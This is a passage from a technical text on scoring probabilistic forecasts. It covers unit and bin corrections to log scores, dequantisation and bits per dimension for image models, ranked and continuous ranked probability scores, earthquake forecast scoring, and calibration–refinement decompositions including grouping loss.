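The change of unit is a special case of a general formula. Suppose a model gives a density for z = g(y), where g is always increasing or always decreasing. A short interval of y with width w becomes an interval of z with width |g′(y)| × w, and both have the same probability. So

p_Y(y) = p_Z(g(y)) × |g′(y)|,

and the log score in terms of y is

−ln p_Y(y) = −ln p_Z(g(y)) − ln |g′(y)|.

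For z = ln y, the derivative is 1/y, so the correction adds ln y to the score on each observation.

Analysts often forget this when they compare a model of y with a model of ln y, for example using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the maximised likelihood, and lower values are better. As Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts*, the likelihood term is the log score, and the 2k term corrects for scoring a model on the data used to fit it.

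Suppose a hydrologist fits one model to 100 river flows y, in cubic metres per second, and another to ln y. The first has an AIC of 790 and the second an AIC of 200. These values are not directly comparable, because the second model's likelihood is a density per unit of ln y, not y. Converting it to a density for y adds 2 Σ ln y to the AIC. If ln y averages 3, the correction is 600 and the second model's AIC becomes 800, so the model of y is better by 10.

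Without the correction, the hydrologist could reverse the ranking by changing the unit. If flows are measured in thousands of cubic metres per second, the first model's AIC falls by 2 × 100 × ln 1000 ≈ 1,382, to −592. The second model's AIC stays at 200, because its intercept absorbs the shift in ln y. With the correction, the AIC difference is 10 in either unit.

Scores on new data need the same correction. For a model of ln(y + 1), the added term is ln(y + 1) instead of ln y. Both models must also cover the same observations, which they don't if the software silently drops days with zero flow before taking logarithms.

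### Integrating a density over bins

To compare a density with probabilities for bins, the evaluator integrates the density over each bin. For a bin from a to b, this gives

P(a < Y ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a),

where F is the model's cumulative distribution. The evaluator can then score both models on the same bins. If a bin is narrow, its probability is close to the density times the width w, so the log score is close to the density score minus log₂ w. Halving the width of narrow bins adds about one bit to every model's score and hardly changes the differences.

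Wide bins can change the ranking of models. Suppose the true temperature distribution is normal, with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. One model has the right mean but a standard deviation of 4 °C, and another has the right standard deviation but a mean of 11 °C.

| Outcomes scored | Too wide (bits) | Too warm (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Density per °C | 3.506 | 3.227 |
| Bins of 1 °C | 3.513 | 3.239 |
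| Bins of 2 °C | 2.532 | 2.271 |
| Below or above 10 °C | 1.000 | 1.114 |

The model that is too warm does better on narrow bins. With only two bins, divided at 10 °C, the model that is too spread out does better, because its extra spread is the same on both sides of 10 °C and doesn't affect the two probabilities.

The evaluator could instead divide each bin's probability by the bin's width and score both models as densities. This is an even-split extension, which spreads the probability evenly within each bin, so the result depends on the scale of measurement.

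### Adding noise to whole-number data

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many image models give a density over continuous values. Such a model can get an arbitrarily good density score by concentrating its probability around the whole numbers. Suppose it spreads its probability equally over 256 spikes, each 0.001 wide and centred on a whole number. Each colour value has a probability of 1/256, which gives a log score of 8 bits, the same as guessing uniformly. But the density inside a spike is 3.9, which gives a density score of −1.97 bits, and narrower spikes lower the density score without limit.

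To prevent this, researchers add random noise to the data, which is called dequantisation. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, describe it as standard practice. In the simplest version, the noise u is uniform between 0 and 1 for each colour value. The density p over continuous images implies a probability for each whole-number image x,

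P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du,

which is the average of p(x + u) over the noise. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

−log P(x) ≤ average of −log p(x + u).

The right-hand side, the density model's score on the noisy data, is therefore an upper bound on the model's log score for the original image and cannot be negative. The model with spikes no longer benefits from them, because nearly all the noisy values fall between the spikes, where its density is zero and its loss is infinite.

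The splitting rule gives the size of the gap between the two sides. The score on a noisy value is the score for its bin plus a score for the position within the bin. The average of the second part is the gap, and it equals the model's excess score against uniform noise. For example, if the density is three times as high in one half of a bin as in the other, the gap is 0.208 bits. The gap is zero only if the density is flat across the bin.

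*Flow++* (2019) credits this argument to Theis and colleagues, who published it in 2015. Its own model learns a noise distribution q(u | x) instead of using uniform noise. The bound then becomes

−log P(x) ≤ average of −log p(x + u) − entropy of q.

*Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) explains that the entropy term stops the learned noise from collapsing to a point, and that the noise must stay inside the bin. The bound is tight when the noise matches the model's distribution within the bin. In *Normalizing Flows* (2019), a review that compared image models, Flow++ had the best scores and was the only model that didn't use uniform noise. An ablation study had found that the change in noise accounted for more of Flow++'s improvement than any other change. Some of its lead may therefore come from a tighter bound rather than better image probabilities.

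*Flow Partition Trees* (2026) improves a model's density in steps, multiplying the current density by a new factor each time. Jensen's inequality also implies that the resulting gain in a bin's log probability is at least the average logarithm of that factor within the bin, weighted by the current density.

Models that predict one colour value at a time don't need a bound, because each bin's probability is the difference between two cumulative probabilities. *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) evaluates pixel models that use this method. A model that gives a joint density for a whole 32 × 32 colour image would need an integral over 3,072 dimensions.

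### Bits per dimension in recent papers

Image papers usually report bits per dimension, which is the total log score in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A uniform guess over the 256 possible levels of each value scores 8. *Image Generation Models* (2026) defines the divisor as the number of pixels, but for colour images the divisor must count each pixel's red, green and blue values separately. Dividing by pixels would triple the score, turning the 3.08 that the paper lists for Flow++ on the CIFAR-10 images into 9.24.

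The conversion also depends on the scale of the pixel values. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rescales them to run from −1 to 1, so each bin is 1/128 wide. Converting a density score on that scale to a probability score adds log₂ 128 = 7 bits per dimension. The paper's model was the first to score below 3 bits per dimension on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, so its density score is below −4.

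Published scores may not measure the same thing even on the same images. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the scores reported for many diffusion models are bounds instead of exact likelihoods. If one model's upper bound is 2.9 and another's exact score is 3.0, the first model is better, but if the bound is 3.1, either could be better.

The choice of bound can affect a score more than the choice of model. Shen and colleagues report 3.53 bits per dimension on 32 × 32 ImageNet images with the usual variational bound and Gaussian noise, but about 3.0 with their own bound. Uniform noise raises the 3.0 to about 3.1. Their derivation also drops an error term that they consider negligible when the starting noise is small. The dataset also has two releases, and one earlier model in their comparison scores 3.44 on one and 3.69 on the other.

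Actual compression is a useful check because a decoder has to recover every image exactly. Shen and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 to 2.57 bits per dimension, slightly more than their bound of 2.5. An earlier model in their table compressed it to 2.37.

Numerical errors can produce impossible scores. Flow-matching models calculate a density by following an equation through many small steps. In *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, Ai, He and colleagues (2025) found that one such model scored 3.12 on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 steps, −9.93 with eight and −111.19 with one. The paper marks the negative scores as invalid. Its own method trains a network to take long steps accurately, and one version scored 3.12 with eight steps and 1.62 with one. Although 1.62 is a possible score, it is no better than 3.12 because the method aims to reproduce the original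 model's score.

Some recent models are no longer designed to give probabilities for the original pixels. Zhai and colleagues found that their model's images looked best when they trained it with Gaussian noise about 20 times as large as the uniform noise. The density then describes noisy images, which makes it harder to convert to probabilities for clean ones. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) also train on noisy images. They compare their model with others by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones and doesn't require a likelihood.

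The same confusion can arise with text. Continuous diffusion language models represent each text as a point in space and learn a density over noisy versions of those points. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows that the density at a point can grow without limit as the noise shrinks, although no text has a probability above 1. A valid bound on the text's log score is the density score, minus the entropy of the noise, plus the loss from decoding the noisy points back into text.

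### Scores for ordered categories

When the categories have an order, the ranked probability score takes into account how far a forecast missed. Let F_k be the forecast probability of the first k categories combined, and let O_k be 1 if the outcome is in one of them and 0 otherwise. With K categories, the score is

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + … + (F_{K−1} − O_{K−1})².

Each term is a one-term Brier score for whether the outcome lies below a particular boundary.

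The two earlier forecasts that gave 0.4 to the correct band, from 10 to 15 °C, had the same log and Brier scores. The first split the remaining 0.6 equally between the neighbouring bands, and the second split it equally between temperatures below freezing and above 30 °C. With boundaries every 5 degrees from 0 to 30, the first has an RPS of 0.18 and the second 0.63, because the second's cumulative probabilities are wrong by 0.3 at all seven boundaries and the first's at only two.

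The unweighted score grows as bins become narrower, because it has more terms. Weighting each term by the bin width fixes this. If t_k are the boundaries and w_k the widths, the weighted score is

Σ w_k (F(t_k) − 1{y ≤ t_k})²,

where 1{y ≤ t_k} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below the boundary and 0 otherwise. As the bins shrink, this sum approaches the integral of the same squared gap over all thresholds t, which is the CRPS. For example, suppose a forecast is uniform between 10 and 14 °C and the temperature is 12.

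| Bin width (°C) | Unweighted RPS | Weighted RPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.344 |
| Approaching 0 | no limit | 0.333 |

The CRPS also has a second form,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. In the example, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.667. Both are distances, so the score is in the same unit as the observation. Changing to Fahrenheit multiplies every forecast's CRPS by 1.8, which leaves rankings and ratios unchanged.

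Gneiting and Raftery also point out that the CRPS can score forecasts that have no ordinary density. A rainfall forecast, for example, often gives a positive probability to exactly zero rain and spreads the rest over positive amounts. A model that gives only bin probabilities is harder to score, because its cumulative distribution is known only at the bin boundaries. The evaluator can score both models at those boundaries, using the bin widths as weights.

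Researchers have long disagreed about whether scores should give credit for near misses. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's view that only the probability of a small interval around the true value should count. They call this view debatable because atmospheric scientists, starting with Epstein in 1969, have proposed scores that take distance from the true value into account.

Because they give this credit, the scores don't follow the splitting rule. Suppose a forecast gives cold 0.5, mild 0.3 and warm 0.2, and the day is mild. The RPS is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Scoring the forecast in two stages gives 0.25 for cold against not cold, and 0.16 for mild against warm given that it isn't cold, a total of 0.41. If the day were cold, the RPS would still include the 0.04 from the boundary between mild and warm, although a cold day doesn't test that distinction.

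Merging neighbouring categories can raise the excess Brier score, but it can't raise the excess RPS as long as the weights on the remaining boundaries stay fixed. The excess RPS is the sum of squared gaps between the forecast and true cumulative probabilities, and removing a boundary removes one term from that sum.

### Earthquakes per cell and per square kilometre

The same problem arises with earthquake forecasts. Some models give an expected number of earthquakes for each cell of a map grid, while others give a continuous intensity, the expected number per square kilometre at each point. Integrating the intensity over a cell gives the expected number in that cell.

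Seismologists usually score cell forecasts with the log-likelihood of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. Written as a loss, without a term that is the same for all models, it is

Σ_i (λ_i − x_i ln λ_i),

where λ_i is the expected number in cell i and x_i the number observed. The corresponding score for an intensity λ(y) is

∫ λ(y) dy − Σ_j ln λ(y_j),

where y_j are the earthquake locations.

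The raw scores differ even when the forecasts agree. Suppose one model forecasts an expected count of one earthquake in each 100-square-kilometre cell, and another forecasts a uniform intensity of 0.01 per square kilometre. When an earthquake occurs, the logarithmic term is −ln 1 = 0 for the first model and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 for the second. The difference is ln 100, the logarithm of the cell's area.

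Brehmer and colleagues prove that this correction works in general. Once the grid is fine enough that no cell contains more than one earthquake, the evaluator adds the logarithm of the area of each cell that had one. The cell score then approaches the intensity score as the cells shrink further. The correction doesn't depend on the forecast, so it cancels when two models are compared on the same cells. Comparing cell forecasts on a sufficiently fine grid therefore amounts to comparing intensities.

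Critics had also objected that earthquakes cluster, which violates the Poisson assumption. Brehmer and colleagues show that the comparison doesn't need this assumption. If the true expected number in a cell is m, the expected score is λ − m ln λ, which is lowest at λ = m whatever the distribution of the counts. Dependence between cells doesn't matter either, because the expected total is the sum of the cells' expected scores. But the score evaluates only a model's expected numbers, so describing clusters correctly improves the score only through its effect on those numbers.

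Clustering makes it harder to tell whether a difference is due to chance. In simulations, Brehmer and colleagues scored five incorrect intensities against the correct one for four kinds of point pattern. The results were similar for all four, but the score differences varied more when the points clustered strongly. An older significance test, the R-test, can reject model A in favour of B and also B in favour of A, because it simulates earthquakes from whichever model it is testing. Later versions avoid this by testing the average score difference, as the Diebold–Mariano test does.

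Brehmer and colleagues then compared four forecasts for Italy, using earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more from 2005 to 2020. Each day, the models gave the expected number of such earthquakes in each of 8,993 cells over the next seven days.

| Model | Mean Poisson score | Mean squared-error score |
|---|---|---|
| LM | 2.68 | 0.8218 |
| SMA (weighted average of the other three) | 2.70 | 0.8248 |
| FMC | 2.76 | 0.8269 |
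| LG | 2.98 | 0.8275 |

Both scores gave the same ranking. FMC did best on days without earthquakes because it consistently forecast the fewest earthquakes. LM beat FMC overall, mainly because it did better in central Italy, where earthquake sequences occurred during the period. FMC did better in the seas around Sicily.

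## Calibration and refinement

An evaluator can use average scores to see which of two models made better forecasts, but not why. A model might score worse because its stated probabilities don't match the frequencies of the outcomes that follow (poor calibration), or because it gives similar forecasts for cases that turn out very differently (poor refinement). Merging outcomes affects calibration and refinement differently, so an evaluator comparing models with different outcome spaces needs to assess them separately.

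### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973 for forecasts of a yes/no event. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities. She gives the probability p_j on a share w_j of all occasions, and the event happens on a fraction f_j of those occasions. Over the whole record it happens with frequency f̄. With the one-term Brier score,

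average score = Σ w_j (p_j − f_j)² − Σ w_j (f_j − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄).

Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because a larger value means less reliable forecasts, so we call that term "miscalibration" below.

To derive the formula, take the occasions on which the forecast was p_j. The outcomes there have mean f_j and variance f_j(1 − f_j). The average squared distance of a set of numbers from any fixed point is their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point, so the average score in this group is

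(p_j − f_j)² + f_j(1 − f_j).

Averaging over the groups gives the miscalibration term plus Σ w_j f_j(1 − f_j), the average variance within groups. The variance over the whole record, f̄(1 − f̄), equals this average plus the variance between groups, Σ w_j (f_j − f̄)². The average variance within groups is therefore uncertainty minus resolution.

In the following record of 100 days, the forecaster is overconfident at both ends.

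| Forecast chance of a wet day | Days | Wet days | Frequency | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.008 | 0.072 |

Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186. Brier's original form sums the squared errors over both outcomes, which doubles every term.

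In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert obtains the same terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. The original forecasts score 0.186. Recalibrated forecasts, which replace 10% with 20% and 90% with 80%, score 0.178. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Miscalibration is the 0.008 by which recalibration improves the score, and resolution is the 0.072 by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant one.

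### Ordering forecasters by refinement

The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg combined uncertainty and resolution into a single refinement term in the early 1980s:

average score = Σ w_j (p_j − f_j)² + Σ w_j f_j(1 − f_j).

In the example this is 0.008 + 0.178. The second sum, the refinement loss, is zero if, for each forecast value, the event either always or never occurs. It is largest when the event occurs with the same frequency after every forecast value.

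Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Someone who forecasts the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart argue that evaluators should not use calibration to identify experts, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. They also show how to improve the calibration of an expert's forecasts as they arrive without losing the expertise in them. For example, when the expert forecasts 90%, the procedure instead forecasts how often the event has occurred after the expert's earlier 90% forecasts.

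DeGroot and Fienberg also asked when one calibrated forecaster is better than another under every proper score. Suppose Ana and Ben are both calibrated. Ana is at least as refined as Ben if someone who sees only her forecasts could imitate his with the help of a random device. Let ν_A(a) and ν_B(b) be the frequencies with which they give the forecasts a and b. The imitator needs probabilities h(b | a) of reporting b after seeing a, such that for every b

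Σ_a h(b | a) ν_A(a) = ν_B(b),

Σ_a a h(b | a) ν_A(a) = b ν_B(b).

These equations require the imitator to give each forecast as often as Ben does, and to be calibrated.

For example, Ana forecasts a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the rest, while Ben forecasts 35% on half and 65% on the rest. The imitator changes Ana's 20% to 35% with probability 3/4 and to 65% otherwise, and changes her 80% to 65% with probability 3/4 and to 35% otherwise. The days labelled 35% are then wet with frequency 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which matches the forecast.

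This is a case of a more general relation that the statistician David Blackwell studied in the 1950s. One experiment is sufficient for another if adding random noise to its result reproduces the other's result. Blackwell proved that one experiment is sufficient for another exactly when everyone who uses the results well does at least as well with the first, whatever decision they face. Sufficiency also applies to uncalibrated forecasters, if the imitation has to match the distribution of forecasts on wet days and on dry days separately. Miscalibration doesn't affect sufficiency, because a user who knows the forecaster's record can correct the forecast probabilities.

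The same ordering holds for refinement losses under every proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a proper score's entropy is concave, so the entropy of a mixture of situations is at least the average of their separate entropies. Ben's groups of days behave like mixtures of Ana's, so his refinement loss can't be lower than hers.

Many pairs of forecasters have no such order. Suppose Carl is also calibrated, and says 0% on 15% of days, 100% on another 15%, and 50% on the rest. Ana has the lower average Brier score (0.16 to his 0.175), but Carl has the lower average log score (0.700 bits to her 0.722). Someone who has to bet on wet or dry each day will be wrong 20% of the time with Ana's forecasts and 35% with Carl's. Someone who acts only when certain can use Carl's forecasts on 30% of days and Ana's on none.

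*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends a graph, called a Murphy curve, that helps to check for such conflicts. It shows the average loss of a user who acts whenever the forecast probability exceeds some threshold. The curve plots this loss for every threshold between 0 and 1, with the penalties for false alarms and missed events set to match the threshold. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted combination of these losses, so a forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere does at least as well under every such score.

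They apply the method to forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration lies below the Korean Space Weather Agency's, so the US forecasts are better for any use. The Korean forecasts are harder to rank against Trinity College Dublin's, because they have the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score.

### The decomposition for any proper score

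The same argument works for any proper score and any number of outcomes. Let p_j, f_j and f̄ now be lists of probabilities or frequencies, one for each outcome, and put occasions in the same group only if their whole forecasts match. Within a group the outcomes have frequencies f_j, so the average score is the entropy H(f_j) plus the excess score d(p_j, f_j). Averaging over groups gives

average score = Σ w_j d(p_j, f_j) + Σ w_j H(f_j).

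A constant forecast of f̄ would score H(f_j) + d(f̄, f_j) in each group and H(f̄) over the whole record. So Σ w_j H(f_j) = H(f̄) − Σ w_j d(f̄, f_j), and

average score = Σ w_j d(p_j, f_j) − Σ w_j d(f̄, f_j) + H(f̄).

The terms are again miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty, and the first two are never negative because the score is proper. Jochen Bröcker established this general form in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). For the 100 days above, the log score has a miscalibration of 0.051 bits, a resolution of 0.222 bits and an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the average score is 0.829 bits.

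*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the refinement loss as the lowest average score anyone could get by applying the same function to every forecast, using no other information. Miscalibration is the part of the score that the best such function would remove.

Siegert notes that the evaluator may replace f̄ with a better reference forecast, which changes both uncertainty and resolution. In his example, a climate model forecasts average European summer temperatures for 27 years, with an average CRPS of 0.138 °C. Its resolution is 0.079 °C relative to the historical distribution, but only 0.043 °C relative to a forecast based on the previous summer, which captures some of the warming trend. Published resolutions are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference.

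### Two meanings of "finer"

People may call a forecaster "finer" because she divides the days into more groups and gives each its own forecast, or because she divides the possible results of a single day into more cells. DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement concerns the first sense, which is about distinguishing situations, while a finer partition distinguishes more outcomes.

Suppose half of all days are settled, with a 20% chance of being wet, and half are unsettled, with an 80% chance. Rain and snow are equally common over the season, so the overall frequencies are 0.5 for dry, 0.25 for rain and 0.25 for snow. Three calibrated forecasters have the following log scores, in bits.

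| Forecaster | Outcomes | Situations | Uncertainty | Resolution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates every day | 3 | 1 | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| Wet 20% or 80% | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Wet 20% or 80%, split evenly | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 0.278 | 1.222 |

The base-rate forecaster gives separate probabilities for rain and snow, but they are the same every day. The dry/wet forecaster can tell settled days from unsettled ones but doesn't separate rain from snow. Splitting its wet probability evenly between rain and snow adds an outcome but no resolution, because the forecast odds of rain against snow are the same every day. Under the log score, extra outcomes add resolution only if the forecaster can tell when each is more likely.

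### What merging outcomes does to each term

A forecast that is fully calibrated on fine outcomes stays calibrated when an evaluator merges them. Full calibration means that, among the days with any particular forecast p, each outcome x occurs with frequency p(x). A cell A of merged outcomes then occurs on those days with frequency p(A), the sum of p(x) over the outcomes in A. Different fine forecasts may have the same coarse probabilities, but A occurs with the same frequency p(A) under each of them, so it also occurs with frequency p(A) among all the days with that coarse forecast.

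A model can be calibrated on a coarse outcome space without being calibrated on a finer one. In the first season of the main example, the model that gave probabilities of 0.5 for dry, 0.4 for rain and 0.1 for snow every day was calibrated on dry versus wet but not on all three outcomes.

Merging can also hide errors about the coarse outcomes. Suppose a model gives dry, rain and snow probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on half of all days, and those days are all dry. On the other half it gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and those days are all rainy. Its miscalibration under the log score is 2.16 bits. Merging rain and snow into "wet" turns both forecasts into a 50% chance of wet. The evaluator therefore puts all the days in a single group, where the errors cancel. Half the days in that group are wet, so the merged forecast is perfectly calibrated.

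Full calibration is hard to test with many outcomes, so machine learning researchers often test weaker properties. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) defines two common ones. Top-label calibration requires only that the model's most probable outcome occur as often as its predicted probability implies. Classwise calibration requires the same of each outcome, ignoring the probabilities of the others.

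A model can lose top-label calibration when outcomes are merged. Suppose a model forecasts rain 0.5, snow 0.3 and dry 0.2 every day, and the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Its top label, rain, is correct half the time, as forecast. If rain and snow are merged into "wet", the top label becomes wet, with a forecast of 0.8 but a frequency of 0.6.

A classwise calibrated model with three outcomes remains classwise calibrated when two of them are merged, because the merged outcome occurs exactly when the third does not. With four outcomes, merging can break classwise calibration. In the next example, each row covers a third of all days.

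| Forecast: sun, cloud, rain, snow | Frequency: sun, cloud, rain, snow | Dry, forecast | Dry, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The forecasts are calibrated for each outcome on its own. When the forecast for sun is 30%, sun occurs on 35% of one group of days and 25% of another, an average of 30%. But if sun and cloud are merged into a single outcome, "dry", the forecasts are no longer calibrated, because dry weather occurs 70% of the time when its forecast is 60%.

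Under the log score, merging outcomes can lower uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration but can't raise them. Uncertainty is an entropy, which merging never raises. Resolution and miscalibration are averages of excess log scores, and merging outcomes within each group never raises those either. Merging can also make the forecasts for different groups identical, so the evaluator has to pool those groups. Pooling can't raise the average excess, because the excess log score of a fixed forecast is a convex function of the true frequencies, so its value at the average frequencies is at most the average of its values in the separate groups.

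A fall in resolution worsens the score and can raise the refinement loss, which is uncertainty minus resolution. This happens in the example where every day was dry after one forecast and rainy after the other. A user who knows the record can infer the outcome exactly from the fine forecasts, so their refinement loss is zero. The coarse forecast is always 50%, and its refinement loss is 1 bit.

The season of settled and unsettled days is a more typical case. Suppose half of the unsettled days are mild, with true probabilities of 0.2 for dry, 0.7 for rain and 0.1 for snow. The other half are cold, and the probabilities for rain and snow are swapped. A detailed model recognises both kinds of day but is too cautious, giving 0.6 to rain or snow, whichever is likelier, and 0.2 to the other. On settled days it correctly gives 0.8 to dry and 0.1 each to rain and snow. The Brier scores sum the squared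 errors over every outcome.

| Term | Log, three outcomes | Log, dry/wet | Brier, three outcomes | Brier, dry/wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Resolution | 0.461 | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.180 |
| Miscalibration | 0.028 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Score | 1.067 | 0.722 | 0.410 | 0.320 |

In this example, merging outcomes lowers every term under both scores, but the Brier score doesn't guarantee this. Merging always lowers its uncertainty term but can raise miscalibration, as it did earlier when merging rain and snow raised the excess. Resolution can rise for the same reason. For the forecaster who splits the wet probability evenly, merging raises the Brier resolution from 0.135 to 0.18, although the coarse forecast contains no new information.

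These results limit what an evaluator can learn by comparing published terms for models with different partitions. The uncertainty term depends only on the weather and the list of outcomes, so a difference in it is not a difference between the models' skill. The detailed model has a log resolution of 0.461 bits and the dry/wet forecaster has 0.278, but the two tie on dry/wet, and the extra 0.183 bits come entirely from telling rain from snow.

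When the partitions are nested and both models have log scores for the same days, comparing each model's performance on its own outcomes supports two one-sided conclusions. If the finer model has less miscalibration than the coarser model, it is also better calibrated on the shared outcomes. If the finer model has less resolution than the coarser model, it also has less on the shared outcomes. For any other comparison, the evaluator should coarsen the finer model's forecasts first and then decompose both scores. The uncertainty terms are then equal, and the evaluator can compare resolution and miscalibration directly.

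### Estimating the terms from limited data

Murphy's formula assumes that the forecaster repeats a few probabilities many times. Models usually produce a different number each day, so evaluators sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10%, and use averages within each bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three terms then no longer add up to the score. The full formula is

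average score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C,

where V is the average variance of the forecasts within a bin, and C is the average covariance within a bin between forecasts and outcomes.

If we put all 100 days of the first table in one bin, the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50%. Miscalibration and resolution are then zero, and the three usual terms add up to 0.25 instead of 0.186. To correct the total, we add the variance of the forecasts (0.128) and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes (0.096), which gives 0.25 + 0.128 − 0.192 = 0.186. The covariance measures useful information that binning discarded, since wet days were more frequent after higher forecasts.

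Stephenson and colleagues found a gap of similar size in forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The 4,928 forecasts had an average score of 0.19, but the three terms added up to 0.25 when all the forecasts were in one bin. The extra components were still substantial with five bins and shrank as the number of bins grew.

Researchers disagree about where the extra components belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution because a one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove them, and find that this makes resolution less sensitive to bin width. Siegert's score differences include them in miscalibration instead. With one bin, that would give the 100-day record a miscalibration of 0.186 − 0.25 = −0.064. He treats a negative value as a sign that the attempted recalibration made the forecasts worse, in which case the evaluator should keep the original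 forecasts.

Wide bins also make forecasts look better calibrated than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Narrow bins can make forecasts look worse calibrated, because each bin holds few forecasts and its observed frequency varies more by chance. If a calibrated forecaster gives the probability p on n independent days, the squared gap between p and the observed frequency averages p(1 − p)/n by chance alone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued the forecasts in the first table would have an average measured miscalibration of 0.0043 over 100 days, more than half of the 0.008 in the table. If every forecast has its own bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1 and resolution appears perfect.

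Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that the event never becomes less frequent as the forecast rises, which removes the need to choose bins. Their method sorts the days by forecast and starts with each distinct forecast as its own group. If the event was more frequent in one group than in the next one up, the method pools the two, and it repeats this until the frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The final groups serve as the bins. The three terms then add up exactly to the average score, and the evaluator has no settings to adjust.

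This works for yes/no events, but forecasts over three or more outcomes have no single order. Grouping cases by the whole forecast soon becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows. With probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 66 possible forecasts for three outcomes and 92,378 for ten. An evaluator with a few thousand cases can therefore estimate full calibration much more easily on a coarse partition than on a fine one. Top-label calibration avoids the problem by reducing every forecast to the yes/no question of whether the model's top answer is right, but that question changes with the outcome space.

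### Grouping loss

Even a perfectly recalibrated model may be missing information that its inputs contain. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, therefore split the refinement loss into two parts. Let q be the true probabilities given everything in the model's inputs, and let f be the frequencies that follow the model's forecast. Then

average score = average d(p, f) + average d(f, q) + average H(q).

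The middle term, the grouping loss, comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. The last term is the irreducible loss, which even the best model with the same inputs would have.

In their example, a model gives four cases a 90% chance of belonging to a class and another four a 30% chance. Three of the first four and two of the last four belong to it. A better model could use the same inputs to give two of the first four cases a 100% chance and the other six 50%. The original model's Brier score, summed over both outcomes, is 0.5. Of this, 0.0625 comes from miscalibration, 0.0625 from grouping together cases with different probabilities, and 0.375 is irreducible. Recalibrating the predictions to 75% and 50% would remove the miscalibration loss, but removing the grouping loss would require a model that uses the inputs better.

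*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes grouping loss as the gap between the information available and the information used in calibration, and relates it to sufficiency. Under a strictly proper score, a forecast has no grouping loss when it retains all the information in the inputs about the outcome.

Grouping loss depends on the outcome space, so a model that uses all the relevant information for one partition can still miss much of it for a finer one. In the season with mild and cold days, the forecaster who splits the wet probability evenly gives both kinds of unsettled day the same forecast. Relative to someone who also knows the temperature, this forecaster's grouping loss is 0.183 bits on three outcomes. On dry/wet the loss is zero, because mild and cold days are equally likely to be wet.

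Measuring grouping loss is difficult because nobody observes the true probability of a single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take cases to which a model gave similar confidence and use a decision tree on the network's internal representation of the inputs to divide them into regions. If the model is right much more often in one region than in another, it has given similar confidence to cases with different true probabilities. They build the tree on half of the data and measure the frequencies on the other half, so that the tree can't create differences by fitting noise. They also subtract the variation expected from small samples and from binning.

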